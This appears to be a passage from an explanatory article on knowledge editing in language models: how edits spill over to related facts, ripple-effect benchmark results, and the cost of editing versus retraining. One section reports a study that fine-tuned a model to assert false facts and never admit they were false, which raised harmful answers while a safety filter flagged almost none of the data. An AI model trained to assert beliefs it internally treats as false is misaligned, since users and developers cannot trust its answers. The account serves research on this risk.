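The new matrix gives (W + Δ)k = v*, as intended. But the same change applies to every other key k′, whose output moves by

(v* − Wk) · (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk)

If the two keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, 60% of the change to one key's output also applies to the other's. If they are at right angles, the other key's output doesn't change. A newer editor, AlphaEdit, restricts Δ so that it leaves the outputs for a chosen set of other keys unchanged.

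When a footballer changes clubs, some other facts should change too, but not all of them. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) points out that Messi's move also changes his league and where he works, and argues for editing the whole event into the model. Teammates are harder still, because if both clubs have about 25 players, one transfer changes the list of teammates for roughly 50 people besides the player himself.

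Recent results show that a single edit often fails to reach such facts. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editors on 100 edits about well-known subjects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of the tests with facts about the musician Prince. The table uses Ronaldo's transfer as an illustration instead:

| What should follow from the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer when the question uses another name for Ronaldo | 100% | 100% | 13% |
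| Facts about the new club, such as the league he plays in | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Logical consequences, such as his new teammates having him as a teammate | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| The right club for a description, such as "the captain of Portugal" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that even after a successful edit, a model can answer the question when it names Ronaldo but fail when it describes him.

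In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five knowledge-editing methods on GPT-J, an older open model. On average, 62.5% of the linked facts had the right new answer after an edit. But 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

In one example, the edit moves the basketball player LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. Every editor got his team right. After MEMIT's edit, the model still said the team was based in Cleveland but gave its home arena as Crypto.com Arena, which is in Los Angeles. ROME and MEMIT also changed the team that had drafted James to the Lakers, although the Cavaliers drafted him.

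Huang and colleagues propose a method that plans the changes to linked facts together and rejects edits that look risky. On Llama 3, it raised the score for logical consequences from 60.5% with AlphaEdit to 72.1%. Even AlphaEdit's score is far above the 21% in the table, but in this test all the editing methods were given the linked facts as well as the main one, so a person or another program had already worked out much of what followed from each change.

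Editing takes little compute compared with training. Huang and colleagues timed several editing methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and each fact took about six to seven seconds on one GPU, not counting the preparation of linked facts. At that speed, 10,000 football transfers would take less than a day. But several methods lost much of their accuracy after 5,000 successive edits, and the same fact needs another edit each time a footballer moves again.

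Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, studied such repeated changes by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the new answer's probability but left the old answer's probability high, so later training could make the model return to the old answer. Their method also trains the model to give the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and looks for weights at which small later changes do little harm. When they revised the same facts several times, the model lost 27% of unrelated knowledge with their method, compared with 46% with the best earlier method.

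### When a model learns to repeat a fact it still treats as false

Teaching a model isolated facts may have a side effect beyond wrong answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false versions of 12 news facts it had learned well. They prepared two sets of training answers for each fact. They produced one set with instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false, and the other with instructions that described a world in which that version was true, including what happened afterwards. They removed the instructions before training.

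The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful or otherwise concerning answers. They used a probe to estimate how strongly the model's internal state still represented the original fact as true. With the first kind of training, the stronger this representation was, the more concerning answers the model gave, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Training on the coherent story led to fewer concerning answers for 11 of the 12 facts. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of training data, so it would not have warned developers.

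Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a real update can look just like a false fact to a model that learned the old answer. This is plausible, but they tested false facts, not genuine changes after a cutoff. An article about Ronaldo's move in 2022 doesn't contradict one about his goals for Real Madrid in 2014, so training on real, dated reports may avoid much of the problem. Their result is a reason to prefer such reports to bare statements of the new answer.

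### Why a newer cutoff doesn't close the gap

Full retraining avoids patching old weights, but it takes a lot of computing. Each round of training for *DatedGPT* took about 2,000 GPU-hours, for a model with only 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 times as many of each would need 10,000 times as much, or about 20 million GPU-hours on the same hardware.

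The new model's facts then begin to age at its cutoff, before anyone can use it. If a developer releases a model L months after its cutoff and replaces it every R months, the age of its knowledge in use runs from L to L + R months. With the constant-rate formula and the average times between changes used earlier, the share of time for which an answer has changed since the cutoff would be:

| Schedule | Ronaldo's club | Al Nassr's coach |
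|---|---|---|
| Release after 4 months, replace every 12 | 16% | 55% |
| Release after 1 month, replace every month | 3% | 12% |

Fully retraining a model every month would be far too expensive, which is the best argument for continued training. Even with monthly replacement, about one in eight answers about the coach would be out of date, assuming the model had learned every fact up to its cutoff.

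That assumption is optimistic. *Set the Clock* fine-tuned LLaMA2 to target several years and got the best results for 2019, three years before the cutoff. The researchers think this is because text about the most recent years was still too scarce. A model retrained next year may therefore improve more on the transfers of 2024 and 2025, which people have had time to write about, than on those from the months just before its cutoff.
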